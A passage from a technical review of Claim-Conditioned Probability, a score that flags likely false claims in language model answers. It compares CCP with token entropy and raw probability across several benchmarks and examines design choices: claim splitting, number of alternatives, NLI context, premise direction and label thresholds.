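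On the human-labelled answers, CCP's best ROC-AUC and best PR-AUC came from different settings. One had a ROC-AUC of 0.691 and a PR-AUC of 0.63, and the other had a ROC-AUC of 0.65 and a PR-AUC of 0.69. One setting of token entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.67 and a PR-AUC of 0.70, so a user who cares about both measures might do as well with token entropy, which needs no NLI model. But on the automatically labelled answers, CCP was better than token entropy on both measures.

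Kernel Token Contradiction's advantage at the top of the ranking is also uncertain. On the human-labelled answers, the researchers tried 30 settings of their own method, 18 of CCP and three of token entropy, which gave their method more chances to score well by luck. The advantage disappeared when they applied their eight best settings to the automatically labelled answers, where their method had a PR-AUC of 0.935 and CCP had 0.937.

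Dentan and colleagues think errors in the automatic labels may have hidden the difference. The top of the ranking contains relatively few claims, so a few wrong labels there can have a large effect. That set also has no ambiguous answers, which might have made the top of the ranking easy for both methods. The researchers give no margins of error, so it is unclear whether CCP's lead of 0.011 in ROC-AUC on the human-labelled answers is meaningful.

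The researchers left out Focus, a score that uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. They acknowledge that Focus did well on two other benchmarks from 2025, HalluEntity and PsiloQA, but the fast software most providers run does not provide attention weights.

### Why the lead over token entropy shrank

In 2024, CCP's ROC-AUC was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than token entropy's on the English biographies and 0.09 higher on the 100 hand-checked claims. The lead was about 0.04 on MUCH and 0.02 on the human-labelled answers in the 2026 comparison. Several differences between the tests probably contributed to the smaller lead, but there are too many to determine how much each one did.

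The later studies may have treated token entropy more favourably. Fadeeva and colleagues gave each claim the entropy of its single most uncertain token. Dentan and colleagues tried four ways of combining the tokens and used the best. They also ignored function words such as "the" for every score. CCP already ignored these words in 2024, which raised its ROC-AUC by 0.03. Token entropy may have improved by a similar amount, although ignoring function words did not improve raw probability in the 2024 test.

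Short answers also have less uncertainty about surface form and claim type for CCP to remove. A biography can change topic at almost any point, but a question about the first Carolingian king calls for a name. Short answers cannot be the whole explanation, because CCP's lead was smallest on the human-labelled set, where most claims come from longer answers.

Language is another likely cause. The NLI model was trained on English sentence pairs, but three of the four languages in the later tests were not English. CCP did worse on MUCH in those languages, especially Spanish. Token entropy does not use an NLI model, so it avoids this problem. The NLI model also compared fragments from MUCH that often made little sense alone, whereas the claims in the biography test were complete statements.

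CCP's lead shrank on MUCH even though the models there sampled their answers. This change should have helped CCP, which, unlike token entropy, takes account of which word the model wrote.

### Scores for whole answers

Some users want one score for an entire answer. In May 2026, Agnimo and colleagues tested CCP and 45 other scores for this purpose. They used three older models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, because one of their datasets, RAGTruth, has human labels only for existing answers from particular models. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the three models, with the number of tokens in the answer as a simple baseline.

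| Task | What counts as an error | CCP | Raw probability | Token entropy | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | A statement that the supplied text does not support | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| PreciseWikiQA | A wrong short answer | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| LongWiki | A long answer with too little supported content | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| NonExistentRefusal | Accepting that an invented thing exists | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

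CCP was better than token entropy on all four tasks and better than raw probability on three. The researchers found that CCP and Cocoa-MSP offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency across tasks and models, but that no score was reliable everywhere. Cocoa-MSP combines raw probability with how much several sampled answers disagree. Some scores that compare ten sampled answers did better than CCP on particular tasks, reaching 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.65 on LongWiki.

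CCP and raw probability ranked the answers similarly. Their rank correlation averaged at least 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. The NLI model therefore changed the ranking somewhat, but much of the information came from the raw probabilities.

On RAGTruth, counting an answer's tokens worked better than CCP. Longer answers more often contained an unsupported statement. For Llama 2 13B, the share that did rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth. CCP multiplies the scores of all the words, so a long answer tends to get a higher uncertainty even if no single word is doubtful. Some of CCP's apparent success on long answers may therefore come from their length.

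To check whether CCP measured more than answer length, Agnimo and colleagues compared answers of similar length. For Mistral 7B, CCP and raw probability still had ROC-AUCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every group. For both Llama 2 models, the two scores were close to guessing or worse. So CCP measured more than length for Mistral 7B, but there is little sign that it did for the Llama 2 models.

These results are only indirect evidence about CCP's intended use, because RAGTruth tests faithfulness to a supplied text rather than factual accuracy. The researchers' version of CCP gave the NLI model single tokens without surrounding words, so it may have performed worse than the 2024 version.

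### Claims that the model did not write

One can also give a model an existing claim and compute CCP from the probabilities the model assigns to the claim's words. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested this with three models and nine datasets. The claims came from people, simple templates and language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models tested. The models received each claim without the question or text that had led to it.

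CCP's average ROC-AUC was 0.698 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.671 with Ministral 8B. Raw probability was slightly better with both, at 0.709 and 0.690. With Phi-4-mini, CCP fell to 0.486, which is no better than guessing, while raw probability reached 0.664. Focus also fell to about 0.50 with this model, so the cause may be technical and not specific to CCP. Across the three models, CCP averaged 0.619, about the same as token entropy at 0.614 and well below raw probability at 0.688.

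CCP may lose its advantage on claims the model didn't write, because the probabilities no longer show how the model chose between facts. When a model writes "1958" in its own text, the topic and sentence structure are already set. In someone else's claim, a word may get a low probability because of the topic, the wording or the fact itself. CCP should remove some of these effects, but the result also depends on whether the ten most probable alternatives include words that fit the other writer's sentence.

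The results varied by language. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that CCP was the best of the five methods they compared in Indonesian (ROC-AUC 0.67) and Romanian (0.71). Relying on an NLI model trained on English therefore does not always seriously weaken CCP in other languages.

INTRA, the researchers' own method, performed best overall, with an average of 0.733. It is a classifier they trained on the model's internal activations, using claims with known labels. Asking the model to reason about a claim and then score it reached 0.720 without any training. Both methods test the model's knowledge more directly than CCP does, but INTRA needs labelled examples, and the other method requires the model to write extra text.

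### Confident errors

CCP cannot separate a confident error from a true claim made with the same confidence, whatever cut-off is used. It measures how much probability the model gave to contradicting alternatives, and a model that is confidently wrong gives them almost none. Suppose a model writes "1867" with a probability of 0.98, but the correct year is 1876. The word's uncertainty can then be at most 0.02, even with a better NLI model or a longer list of alternatives.

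A model can make a confident error because of its training data or because of an earlier error. Suppose a model names the wrong person as a company's founder and then gives that person's nationality. The labelling instructions for MUCH count both statements as false, even if the nationality is correct for the person named. The model may have been uncertain about the name, but once the name is in the text, the nationality can follow with high probability. CCP might therefore flag the first error and miss the second.

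None of the studies counted confident errors separately. At a false alarm rate of 10% on MUCH, CCP missed 52% of false claims. Some of these were confident errors, but others may have been claims for which the NLI model wrongly discarded a competing answer. The labels can also be doubtful. For example, the 2024 study labeled as false the claim that Carl Sagan was a prolific writer, which many readers would accept as true. Its uncertainty, 0.001, was among the lowest of the claims labeled false.

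An outside source can reveal errors that don't show up in the model's own probabilities. In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, models asked to score claims had an average ROC-AUC of 0.720 using only their own knowledge and 0.775 when they also had web search results. The improvement was modest, partly because a search can return irrelevant or misleading results.

Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that the score is meant to direct human attention to risky passages and does not eliminate hallucinations. This defence is reasonable if readers understand that text without a flag is unchecked. In the example of 1,000 claims based on the MUCH results, 786 would have no flag, and 156 of those, about one in five, would be false.

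## Getting the claims and the alternative tokens

Before the NLI model can compare anything, a program has to supply the claims, the tokens that state each claim, and the alternatives at each of those tokens. The scores don't show errors made at this stage. If the program misses a false claim, that claim gets no score and appears to the reader without a flag.

### Splitting with a language model

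Fadeeva and colleagues used one prompt to an OpenAI model to list the claims and another to match them to the text. In the second prompt, they gave the model one claim and the sentence it came from, and asked for the words in the sentence that support the claim, in the order they appear. Neither step uses the NLI model.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.extract_claims* follows the same plan, one sentence at a time. Its example, slightly shortened, is "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola." For the claim that Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949, the second prompt should return "Lanny", "Flaherty", "born", "on", "December", "18" and "1949". The program searches the sentence for these words from left to right and records the tokens they overlap. CCP then scores only those tokens. The OpenAI model's wording of the claim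 is for the reader, or for a fact-checker who has to label it.

Claims can share tokens. "Flaherty" belongs to the claims about his nationality, his profession and his birth, so any uncertainty at his name counts against all of them.

The program discards a claim if a listed word is missing from the sentence or out of order. Suppose the sentence is "In 1949 Flaherty was born in Pensacola" and the OpenAI model lists "Flaherty", "born", "in" and "1949", in the order of the claim. The program matches "Flaherty", "born" and the second "in", then reaches the end of the sentence without finding "1949" and drops the claim. About 5% of Vicuna 13b's claims failed to match, some because the OpenAI model listed words that were not in the text and others because it declined to answer. Dentan and colleagues consider a loss of this size unacceptable in many applications.

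LM-Polygraph can also lose claims when it splits the text into sentences. It splits at every full stop, including the one in "George W. Bush", so the OpenAI model may receive only part of a sentence. It also drops the last sentence if the text does not end with a full stop or similar mark, because an unfinished sentence could lead the OpenAI model to invent claims. This is sensible for a biography that has reached its length limit, but it means that a one-word answer without a full stop, such as "Paris", yields no claims.

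Dentan and colleagues also object to the amount of computation required. The splitting model has to write out all the claims, which they estimate takes at least as much computation as writing the original answer. The list can also change from one run to the next. Fadeeva and colleagues suggested using a much smaller model trained for the task. *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (2025) describes several such models, which have been released. Its data come from about 17,500 claims that annotators extracted from Wikipedia sentences. Such a model replaces only the first step, so a program still has to match each claim to its words. Wikipedia's edited prose may also be easier to split than a chatbot's answer.

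### Splitting by rule

For the MUCH benchmark, Dentan and colleagues wrote a program, much_segmenter, that splits text into claims without a language model. It starts a new claim at each punctuation mark or stop word (a common function word such as "is" or "on"). If several of these come in a row, only the first starts a claim. The program then assigns each token to the claim it falls in.

Leaving aside the final full stop, these rules divide the example sentence into five pieces:

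- Lanny Flaherty
- is an American actor born
- on December 18
- , 1949
- , in Pensacola

"Is" starts the second piece, and "an" stays in that piece because it follows another stop word. Each comma starts a new piece, and "in" stays in the same piece as the comma before it.

Every token ends up in exactly one piece, so matching cannot fail, and the same text always gives the same pieces. According to PyPI's *much segmenter*, the program's download page, splitting the benchmark's 392,022 characters took six seconds, about 0.2% of the time the models needed to write the answers. The program covers English, French, Spanish and German. Its developers expect it to adapt easily to languages with similar punctuation and stop words, but have not tested this.

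The main drawback is that the pieces often make no sense alone. A user who sees a flag on ", 1949" has to look back to find out what happened that year. An NLI model also needs context, so Dentan and colleagues gave it the eight tokens on either side of the one it was comparing.

The boundaries don't always follow the facts, either. "Is an American actor born" contains both a nationality and a profession. Under the MUCH labelling instructions, one false statement makes the whole piece false, so if Flaherty were a British actor, the correct profession would count as an error too. The date of birth is split across two pieces and has no score of its own. This can help if only the year is wrong, because only the year is flagged.

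Scoring each token separately would avoid these problems but create another. If a model writes "$1,699" and the price is wrong, the error involves the tokens "$", "1", "," and "699". Dentan and colleagues point out that the dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the correct price, so labeling them true or false would be arbitrary.

Rule-based splitting suits a service that has to check text as a model writes it, while splitting with a language model is better when a person will read and verify the claims one by one. It is unclear which method helps CCP rank claims better, because the 2024 tests and MUCH used different texts as well as different splitting methods.

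### How many alternatives to collect

In 2024, Fadeeva and colleagues found that reducing K, the number of alternatives, from ten to five lowered CCP's ROC-AUC by 0.02, and that smaller values of K lowered it more. Raising K beyond about eight brought no further gain.

More recent tests found a small benefit from using more than ten alternatives. On MUCH, Dentan and colleagues raised K from 10 to 24, and ROC-AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.775. In their August 2026 comparison, they tried both values with nine combinations of NLI model and NLI context. On the human-labelled answers, 24 alternatives gave a higher ROC-AUC every time, but only by 0.002 to 0.009. For the best-scoring combination, ROC-AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.691 and computing time increased by about 30%.

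The gains are small because the extra alternatives usually have little probability. Suppose that among the first ten alternatives, those that entail the text have a total probability of 0.60, those that contradict it have 0.25 and neutral ones have 0.13. The rest of the vocabulary then has 0.02. CCP is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. Even if every remaining token contradicted the text, CCP would fall only to 0.60/0.87, or 0.69.

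A larger K also lowers the minimum score of the most probable token, from 0.1 with ten alternatives to about 0.04 with 24. This may help separate the most uncertain claims from one another. In the August 2026 comparison, PR-AUC up to 20% recall rose by 0.009 to 0.015 with the two larger NLI models.

Ten is therefore a reasonable default. Using 24 makes sense if the probabilities are already available and the extra NLI comparisons are affordable.

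### Whole words and parts of words

The formula for CCP compares words, but a token may be only part of a word, so Fadeeva and colleagues build whole words with beam search. The search starts with the K most probable tokens and extends each one with likely next tokens, keeping the K most probable combinations at each step until it has complete words. A word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

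The commonly used LM-Polygraph library skips this step. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs* collects the ten most probable single tokens at each position. LM-Polygraph's code for comparing alternatives within a claim then replaces one token at a time and cuts off the text after it. If the token is the first part of a word, the NLI model has to compare two unfinished words.

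For example, suppose a model writes "The school opened in 1902", and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the year into "19" and "02". At the first position, "19" has a probability of 0.60 and "18" has 0.40. After "19", "02" has a probability of 0.90 and "01" has 0.10. After "18", "98" has a probability of 1. The probabilities of the full years are therefore 0.54 for 1902, 0.40 for 1898, and 0.06 for 1901.

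| Method | First comparison | Label | CCP for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | "opened in 1902" and "opened in 1898" | contradicting | 0.54 |
| Single tokens | "opened in 19" and "opened in 18" | contradicting | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 |
| Single tokens | "opened in 19" and "opened in 18" | neutral | 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 |

If the labels are correct, scoring single tokens gives the same result as scoring whole words, because the scores of the year's two parts multiply to the score of the whole year. But "opened in 19" does not state a year, and an NLI model trained on complete sentences could easily label it neutral towards "opened in 18". The score would then rise from 0.54 to 0.90 and barely reflect a serious doubt about the year.

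Splitting a word into tokens does less harm when the uncertainty is at the end of the word. If the language model were choosing only between 1902 and 1901, the NLI model would receive both years in full at the second token. In ordinary words, however, the uncertainty is usually at the beginning. If "painting" is split into "paint" and "ing", the language model chooses between painting and acting at "paint", and "ing" is then almost certain to follow.

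A model can also write the same year with different tokens. For example, 1902 could begin with "190" or "19", but an NLI model might label "opened in 190" as contradicting "opened in 19". Kernel Token Contradiction avoids this by treating two tokens as not contradictory if one is the beginning of the other. Dentan and colleagues reason that the model can still write the missing part at the next step. LM-Polygraph's published code for CCP has no such rule.

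Beam search requires extra runs of the language model, so it can't be done from many stored datasets alone. MUCH, for example, contains the 24 most probable tokens at each position of the text the model wrote. If the text says "1902", the data include the probability of "18" as an alternative to "19", but not the probabilities of the tokens that would have followed "18".

It is also unclear how much using whole words instead of single tokens improves CCP. Fadeeva and colleagues tested five other design choices in 2024, but not this one. The later tests used single tokens, which may be another reason CCP's lead over token entropy shrank.

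### Sampled text

Sampling can produce a token that is not the most probable alternative, or one that is outside the list, so the program must find the sampled token before comparing the alternatives with it.

LM-Polygraph's code looks for the written token among the ten most probable tokens and moves it to the front of the list. If the written token is not among them, the code does not add it. The version of CCP for whole answers treats the first token in the list as the written one, compares the other alternatives with it, and always counts it as entailing. Because of how the code orders the list, when the written token is missing, the tenth most probable token comes first, and CCP scores a word that does not appear in the text. This cannot happen under greedy decoding, for which the library's code is named, but a user who turns on sampling could easily overlook the problem.

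When the written token is missing from the list of K alternatives, the simplest solution is to add it with its own probability, giving K + 1 alternatives. Dentan and colleagues left out answers with missing tokens when they built MUCH. That is fine for a benchmark, but a service that checks answers for users cannot discard the ones that are hard to score.

CCP also depends on temperature, which controls how random sampling is. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely. If a year has a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1 and a contradicting year has 0.40, CCP is 0.60. At temperature 0.7, the probabilities become 0.64 and 0.36, so CCP rises to 0.64, although the model and its text are the same. A user should therefore calculate all scores at one temperature, even if the answers come from different settings, so that a single cut-off treats them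 the same way.

### Text scored afterwards

If nobody saved the probabilities when a model wrote a text, running the text through the model again can often recover them. Agnimo and colleagues did this for RAGTruth with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the existing text instead of letting it choose each next token.

Teacher forcing needs the same model and the full original prompt, including any documents it contained. Saving the original tokens is also safest, because a tokenizer can split the finished text differently from how the model generated it. The alternatives at a position would then belong to a different part of a word.

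LM-Polygraph has a component that reads probabilities from the output of vLLM, a program for serving language models, without generating the text again. The description in *lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.vllm_logprobs_extraction module* mentions the probabilities but not the lists of alternatives that CCP needs, so a user may have to assemble those separately.

### Access through commercial services

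With an open-weight model, a user can choose K freely and build whole words with beam search. Commercial services are more restrictive. OpenAI limited Fadeeva and colleagues to five alternatives in 2024, but providers can change such limits or set different ones for different models, so a user has to check the current documentation for the exact model.

If a service returns only the probability of the written token, a user can calculate raw probability but not CCP. If it also returns a list of alternatives with their probabilities, a user can calculate CCP from single tokens. To calculate CCP from whole words, the service must also let the user continue the text from an alternative that the model did not choose.

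Access to token probabilities was still a problem in August 2026, when Dentan and colleagues listed their score's need for them as a limitation. They left to future work the case of services that return only some of the probabilities, or approximate ones.

If a service is closed, an open-weight model can score its text instead. Fadeeva and colleagues advise against evaluating scores this way, because the text can differ greatly from what that model would have written. Tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues in 2026 support this advice, since CCP did worse on average than raw probability on claims that the scoring model had not necessarily written.

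## What text the inference model compares, and in which direction

For each alternative, the program builds two short texts, one with the word the language model wrote and one with the alternative in its place. For "She studied painting" and the alternative "acting", the NLI model receives "She studied painting" and "She studied acting", and returns a label for the pair. A user has to decide how many surrounding words to include and which text to use as the premise. Published versions of CCP differ on both points.

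### Building the two texts

In their derivation, Fadeeva and colleagues put all the text before the target word into both copies, but in practice they include only the earlier words that belong to the same claim. Suppose a model writes "After leaving school in Ohio she studied painting in Rome." and the claim is that she studied painting. The NLI model then receives only the claim's words, "she", "studied" and "painting". The table compares this with three other kinds of NLI context, assuming that each word is one token and the full stop is another.

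| NLI context | Text with the written word | Text with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the same claim | she studied painting | she studied acting |
| None | painting | acting |
| The sentence so far | After leaving school in Ohio she studied painting | After leaving school in Ohio she studied acting |
| Three tokens on each side | Ohio she studied painting in Rome. | Ohio she studied acting in Rome. |

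Text made from the words of a claim can be ungrammatical. In the earlier sentence about Lanny Flaherty, the text for checking his year of birth would be "Lanny Flaherty born on December 18 1949". The first word of a claim has no claim words before it, so the NLI model compares "Lanny" with its alternatives without context. The code for claims in LM-Polygraph works the same way but replaces single tokens instead of whole words.

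### The 2024 test of context

Fadeeva and colleagues tested three kinds of NLI context on Vicuna 13b's English biographies, using FactScore's labels.

| NLI context | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the same claim | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| The sentence so far | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Giving the NLI model the whole sentence generated so far removed the benefit of using the model. Raw probability, which doesn't require an NLI model, had a ROC-AUC of 0.60 and a PR-AUC of 0.18 on the same biographies.

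The researchers' explanation is that the NLI model was influenced more by the shared text than by the words that differed, so it labelled many pairs as entailing. In the example, both longer texts say that she left school in Ohio and then studied something, and they differ in only one word out of eight, compared with one in three when the texts contain only the claim's own words.

If the NLI model labels too many alternatives as entailing, claims look more reliable than they are. In the painting example, CCP rises from 0.71 to 0.88 if the model labels "acting" as entailing, and to 1 if it also labels "sculpture" that way. If this happens often enough, true and false claims all score close to 1, and ranking by CCP barely separates them.

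The difference between using the claim's words as context and using no context is much less certain. Their ROC-AUCs differ by 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.03 on each, and their PR-AUCs are equal. There is still a good reason to include some context, because without it the same two words get the same label wherever they appear. "1958" and "1959" conflict as years of birth, but not necessarily as years in which someone won a prize, since a person can win in both.

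### Windows of surrounding tokens

The claim's own words are useful as context only if they form a statement. Many fragments in the MUCH benchmark don't, so Dentan and colleagues used a window of tokens on both sides of the target, including tokens from other claims. With 24 alternatives, widening the window from three to eight tokens on each side raised CCP's ROC-AUC from 0.766 to 0.775 and its PR-AUC from 0.619 to 0.643.

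In August 2026, Dentan and colleagues tested the same windows with NLI models of different sizes and on human-labelled answers. The table gives their results with 24 alternatives, where PR-AUC covers only recall up to 20%.

| NLI model | Tokens on each side | Human labels: ROC-AUC | Human labels: PR-AUC | Automatic labels: ROC-AUC | Automatic labels: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M parameters | 3 | 0.683 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.894 |
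| 350M parameters | 5 | 0.691 | 0.633 | 0.772 | 0.909 |
| 350M parameters | 8 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.775 | 0.924 |
| 100M parameters | 3 | 0.673 | 0.647 | 0.765 | 0.908 |
| 100M parameters | 5 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.768 | 0.918 |
| 100M parameters | 8 | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.772 | 0.937 |

Wider windows improved the top of the ranking for both NLI models and both sets of labels, but their effect on the whole ranking was less consistent. On the human-labelled answers, ROC-AUC rose slightly with the larger NLI model but fell by 0.023 with the smaller one. The same pattern held with ten alternatives. The answers with automatic labels come from MUCH, so those results mostly repeat the 2025 test and are not independent support for it.

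The researchers also tried an NLI model with 70 million parameters, but it is binary and does not distinguish contradiction from neutral. Its ROC-AUC was below 0.58 with every window.

It is unclear why a wider window would help the top of the ranking and harm the rest. The smaller NLI model may label more pairs as entailing when they share more text, as in the 2024 test. Fewer claims would then have high uncertainty, and those that did would contain clearer contradictions. Flags at the top of the ranking would be more reliable, but the many claims with scores near 1 would be harder to rank. Checking this would require counting the labels for each window.

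A window also differs from the 2024 method by including words after the target. This can help when a token is only part of a word. In the earlier example about the school, the NLI model had to compare "opened in 19" with "opened in 18". With the next token included, it compares "opened in 1902" with "opened in 1802". The language model might have continued "18" differently, but both texts now contain a full year, so they clearly conflict.

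Later words can also fail to fit the replacement, because they were generated to follow the original word. Replacing "painting" with "at" gives "she studied at in Rome", and it is hard to predict how an NLI model will label this. The 2024 method stops at "she studied at", which is unfinished but could still become a normal sentence. Using a window of eight tokens also delays the score, because the language model has to generate them all before the program can check the target.

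### Whether the two findings conflict

A longer context made CCP worse in the 2024 test but usually improved it in the later tests. These findings are compatible because the tests made different comparisons.

The 2024 test compared a claim's own words with everything earlier in the sentence, which could add dozens of words, mostly from other claims. In the later tests, the widest window had only sixteen tokens besides the target, and the narrowest had six. Some of those six could be punctuation or parts of words, so the NLI model may have had too little text to identify what the target was about. A few more words could help in that case, even if a long sentence would not.

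No one has tested both kinds of context on the same texts, so it is unknown whether a window would work as well as the claim's own words on biographies. The 2024 test also used only English, while most of the later answers were in other languages. The claim's own words are the best-supported choice for claims that a language model has extracted. A window of five or eight tokens on each side is reasonable for fragments made by a rule, and eight is better for a user who mainly cares about the top of the ranking.

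### Why direction matters

Studying painting implies studying art but not the reverse, so the order of the texts matters whenever one word is broader than the other. Such pairs are common among places, jobs and subjects of study, such as "Ohio" and "Cleveland" or "scientist" and "physicist". Order matters less for exact dates, since two different years of birth contradict each other. Contradiction holds in both directions, but an NLI model may mistakenly return "contradicting" in one direction and "neutral" in the other.

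### Three rules for direction

The formula by Fadeeva and colleagues uses the alternative's text as the premise and the original text as the hypothesis. An alternative counts as entailing if "the new instance entails the original prediction". If the language model wrote "painting" and the alternative is "art", the NLI model tests whether "She studied art" entails "She studied painting". The correct label is neutral, so the calculation excludes "art".

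This conflicts with the paper's discussion, which treats "art" and "painting" as two wordings of the same claim. The formula matches that discussion if the model wrote "art" and the alternative is "painting". If the model wrote "painting" and the alternative is "art", the formula matches only if the NLI model labels the pair as entailment, even though "art" does not strictly entail "painting".

LM-Polygraph version 0.4.0 appears to do the reverse in its score for whole answers. The library stores the labels from both directions in a grid, with a row for each premise and a column for each hypothesis. The score uses only the first row, where the written word is the premise. This conclusion assumes that the grid had the same order in version 0.4.0, because the available code for filling it, in LM-Polygraph's current documentation, is from a later version.

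Agnimo and colleagues combine the labels from both directions:

| Labels in the two directions | Combined label |
|---|---|
| Both entailing | Entailing |
| One entailing, one neutral | Entailing |
| Both contradicting | Contradicting |
| One contradicting, one neutral | Contradicting |
| One entailing, one contradicting | Neutral |
| Both neutral | Neutral |

They used a later revision of LM-Polygraph and did not change its scores, so the library itself seems to have changed to this rule after version 0.4.0. Updating the library could therefore change the CCP scores for the same text.

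The combined rule requires entailment in only one direction, as long as the other label is not a contradiction, so it is more lenient than the rule in semantic entropy, which requires entailment in both. It also discards fewer alternatives, because the combined label is neutral only when both directions are neutral.

### The three rules on the painting example

The table applies each rule to the six alternatives in the painting example. The labels are correct and follow the looser standard, under which two different subjects conflict. The last column uses the same probabilities but shows the result if sampling had produced "art", which had a probability of 0.20.

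| Rule | CCP if the text says "painting" | CCP if the text says "art" |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative as premise | 0.40/0.65 = 0.62 | 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 |
| Written word as premise | 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 | 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 |
| Both directions combined | 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 | 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 |

If the text says "painting", only the label for "art" depends on the rule. "Art" is neutral when the alternative is the premise, and entailing when the written word is the premise or both directions are combined. The earlier result of 0.71 therefore depends on using one of the latter two rules.

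If the text says "art", the labels of "painting" and "sculpture" depend on which word is the premise. Each entails "art", so using the alternative as the premise adds their combined probability of 0.50 to the 0.20 for "art". If the written word is the premise, both are neutral, because studying art doesn't imply studying painting or sculpture. That leaves 0.20 for "art" against 0.15 for "acting".

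Using the alternative as the premise is easier to justify logically. An alternative that entails the written claim supports it, since the claim must be true if the alternative is. For example, if a model gives some probability to "painting" and "sculpture", both are good evidence for "She studied art". A broader alternative gives much weaker support, because it can be true when the written claim is false.

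Suppose a model writes that someone was born in Cleveland, with a probability of 0.45. The alternatives are "Ohio", with 0.35, and "Columbus", another city in Ohio, with 0.20. If the written word is the premise, "Ohio" is entailed and CCP is 0.45 + 0.35, or 0.80. But the model's confidence in Ohio is no reason to prefer Cleveland to Columbus. If the alternative is the premise, "Ohio" is neutral and CCP is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. Dividing the probability of "Ohio" between the two cities in proportion to their own probabilities gives the same result.

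The combined rule also gives 0.80 here. It counts a broader or narrower alternative as support, so with correct labels its score is never lower than that of either other rule. It can also catch a contradiction that the NLI model misses in one direction. If the model labels "acting" neutral in one order and contradicting in the other, the combined rule keeps "acting" in the denominator.

These arguments depend on the NLI model's labels being mostly correct. Neither the 2024 tests of CCP's design nor the later window tests compared directions, so it is unknown which rule best separates true claims from false ones in practice.

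### Different procedures under one name

The published results for CCP come from procedures that differ in more than direction.

| Version | Unit | NLI context | Premise | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Whole words | Earlier words of the same claim | Alternative | Score of 1 |
| LM-Polygraph 0.4.0, whole answers | Single tokens | None | Written word | Scored like other tokens |
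| Agnimo and colleagues | Single tokens | None | Each in turn | Scored like other tokens |
| Dentan and colleagues, MUCH | Single tokens | Eight tokens on each side | Not stated in the paper | Left out |

Agnimo and colleagues left out the context and also scored function words, and both differences may have lowered their results. In the 2024 tests, scoring function words lowered ROC-AUC by 0.03, and removing the context lowered it by 0.02. The combined loss may not equal the sum of the two, especially on a different task.

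Comparing function words without context is particularly likely to produce meaningless labels. In "She was born in Rome", a language model might give both "in" and "near" a high probability, but an NLI model that receives only those two words has no statements to compare. LM-Polygraph also removes punctuation from the ends of tokens before comparing them without context, so a comma or a dollar sign becomes an empty text that the NLI model must still label.

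Small errors of this kind can add up in a long answer. The RAGTruth answers that Agnimo and colleagues tested averaged 194 tokens. If 100 tokens in such an answer are function words or punctuation marks with a CCP of 0.99 each, they alone reduce the product to 0.37. This may be one reason CCP followed answer length so closely in that study.

The 2024 paper and LM-Polygraph 0.4.0 also use different scales for the final score. Uncertainty runs from 0 to 1 in the paper, but the library only negates the product of the CCPs, so its scores run from −1 to 0. Both scales give the same ranking if the products are the same, but a cut-off of 0.3 on the paper's scale corresponds to −0.7 on the library's.

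### What to report

The name "CCP" and a citation of the 2024 paper are not enough to reproduce a result. Agnimo and colleagues set a good example by identifying the exact revision of the library and deriving their formulas from its code instead of from the original papers. A reproducible description should state:

- whether the program replaces whole words or single tokens, and whether it removes spaces or punctuation first
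- which words before and after the target the NLI model receives, and what happens when there are none
- which text is the premise or, if the program uses both directions, how it combines every possible pair of labels
- the exact NLI model and the rule for turning its probabilities into labels
- the number of alternatives, and what happens if the written token is not among them
- how the program treats function words and punctuation
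- how it combines the word scores, and whether the final score runs from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0
- the version or revision of any library

It also helps to publish one comparison exactly as the NLI model received it. For example, a report could give the premise "she studied art", the hypothesis "she studied painting" and the label "neutral". Other researchers could then see the unit, the context and the direction, and use the example to check a new implementation.

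## Setting the entailment and contradiction thresholds

Standard CCP has no label thresholds to set. Fadeeva and colleagues use an NLI model to label each alternative as entailing, contradicting or neutral. The model computes a probability for each label, and the three probabilities add up to 1. LM-Polygraph's code uses only the most probable label in the rest of the calculation (highest-probability labelling).

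Because there are three labels, the most probable one can be chosen with little more than a third of the probability. If the NLI model gives an alternative 0.36 for entailment, 0.33 for neutral and 0.31 for contradiction, CCP counts the alternative as full agreement with the text, just as it would if entailment had 0.99.

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) makes a broader objection to such labels. Two pairs of texts can share a label even though the hypothesis is much more likely in one pair than in the other. The paper proposes models that predict how probable people consider the hypothesis, whereas the probabilities from an ordinary NLI model measure its confidence in each label. If "She studied art" gets 0.55 for entailment, the label was a close call, but that does not mean there is a 55% chance that she studied art. Keeping only the highest-probability label loses the information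 that the call was close.

### Two explicit thresholds

A user can replace highest-probability labelling with an entailment threshold and a contradiction threshold:

- An alternative is entailing if its entailment probability reaches the entailment threshold.
- It is contradicting if its contradiction probability reaches the contradiction threshold.
- It is neutral if it reaches neither.

The entailment and contradiction thresholds are used to sort the alternatives at each word. The word the model wrote counts as entailing whatever the thresholds are. The cut-off for flagging a claim is separate and applies to the finished score.

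Setting both thresholds to 0.5 gives the same label as highest-probability labelling when one label has more than half the probability, and gives neutral when no label reaches half. If the thresholds add up to 1 or less, an alternative can meet both, so the program needs a rule for that case, such as choosing the more probable of the two labels.
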